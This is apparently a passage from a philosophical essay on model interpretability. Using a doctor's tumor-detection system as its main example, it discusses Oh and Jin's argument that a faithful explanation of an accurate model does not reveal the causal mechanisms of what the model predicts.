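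In the last case, a model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading features, but it could still work differently from the thing it predicts. A mechanical planetarium might show where each planet will be on any date. Someone who took it apart could learn what every gear does, but would be wrong to conclude that gears move the planets.

Oh and Jin argue that designing the network so that it can represent only the true causal structure would not avoid the problem, because the designers would have supplied that structure themselves and could not claim to have discovered it in the network. They accept that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided that independent theory or experiments give scientists a reason to take those hypotheses seriously.

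Their argument seems right, and it would refute anyone who cited the doctor's system as proof of how tumors grow. But the doctor wants to know whether this patient has cancer, and for that the system doesn't have to work the way the disease does. A barometer helps to predict storms without working like a storm. Similarly, the tumor causes the ragged outline, and the system infers the tumor from it. Oh and Jin say that a person may be justified in believing a reliable model's prediction without any account of why it is right. Their perfect model illustrates the difference, since it would teach scientists nothing certain about mechanisms, yet everyone should believe its answers.

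The argument does matter to the doctor when she goes beyond the cases the system has been tested on. Whether a sign will still indicate cancer at another hospital depends on why it indicated cancer at the first. That is a fact about the disease and the patients, so she can't learn it by inspecting the network. She does know from medicine that tumors often look ragged because they grow into the surrounding tissue, and that they do this wherever the patient lives. She also knows that tuberculosis scars can look ragged, so a ragged outline may not mean cancer. If the system relied on the unexplained texture instead, she would have no such medical knowledge to use, and even with a perfectly faithful explanation of the system, she would have to wait for biopsy results from the other hospital.
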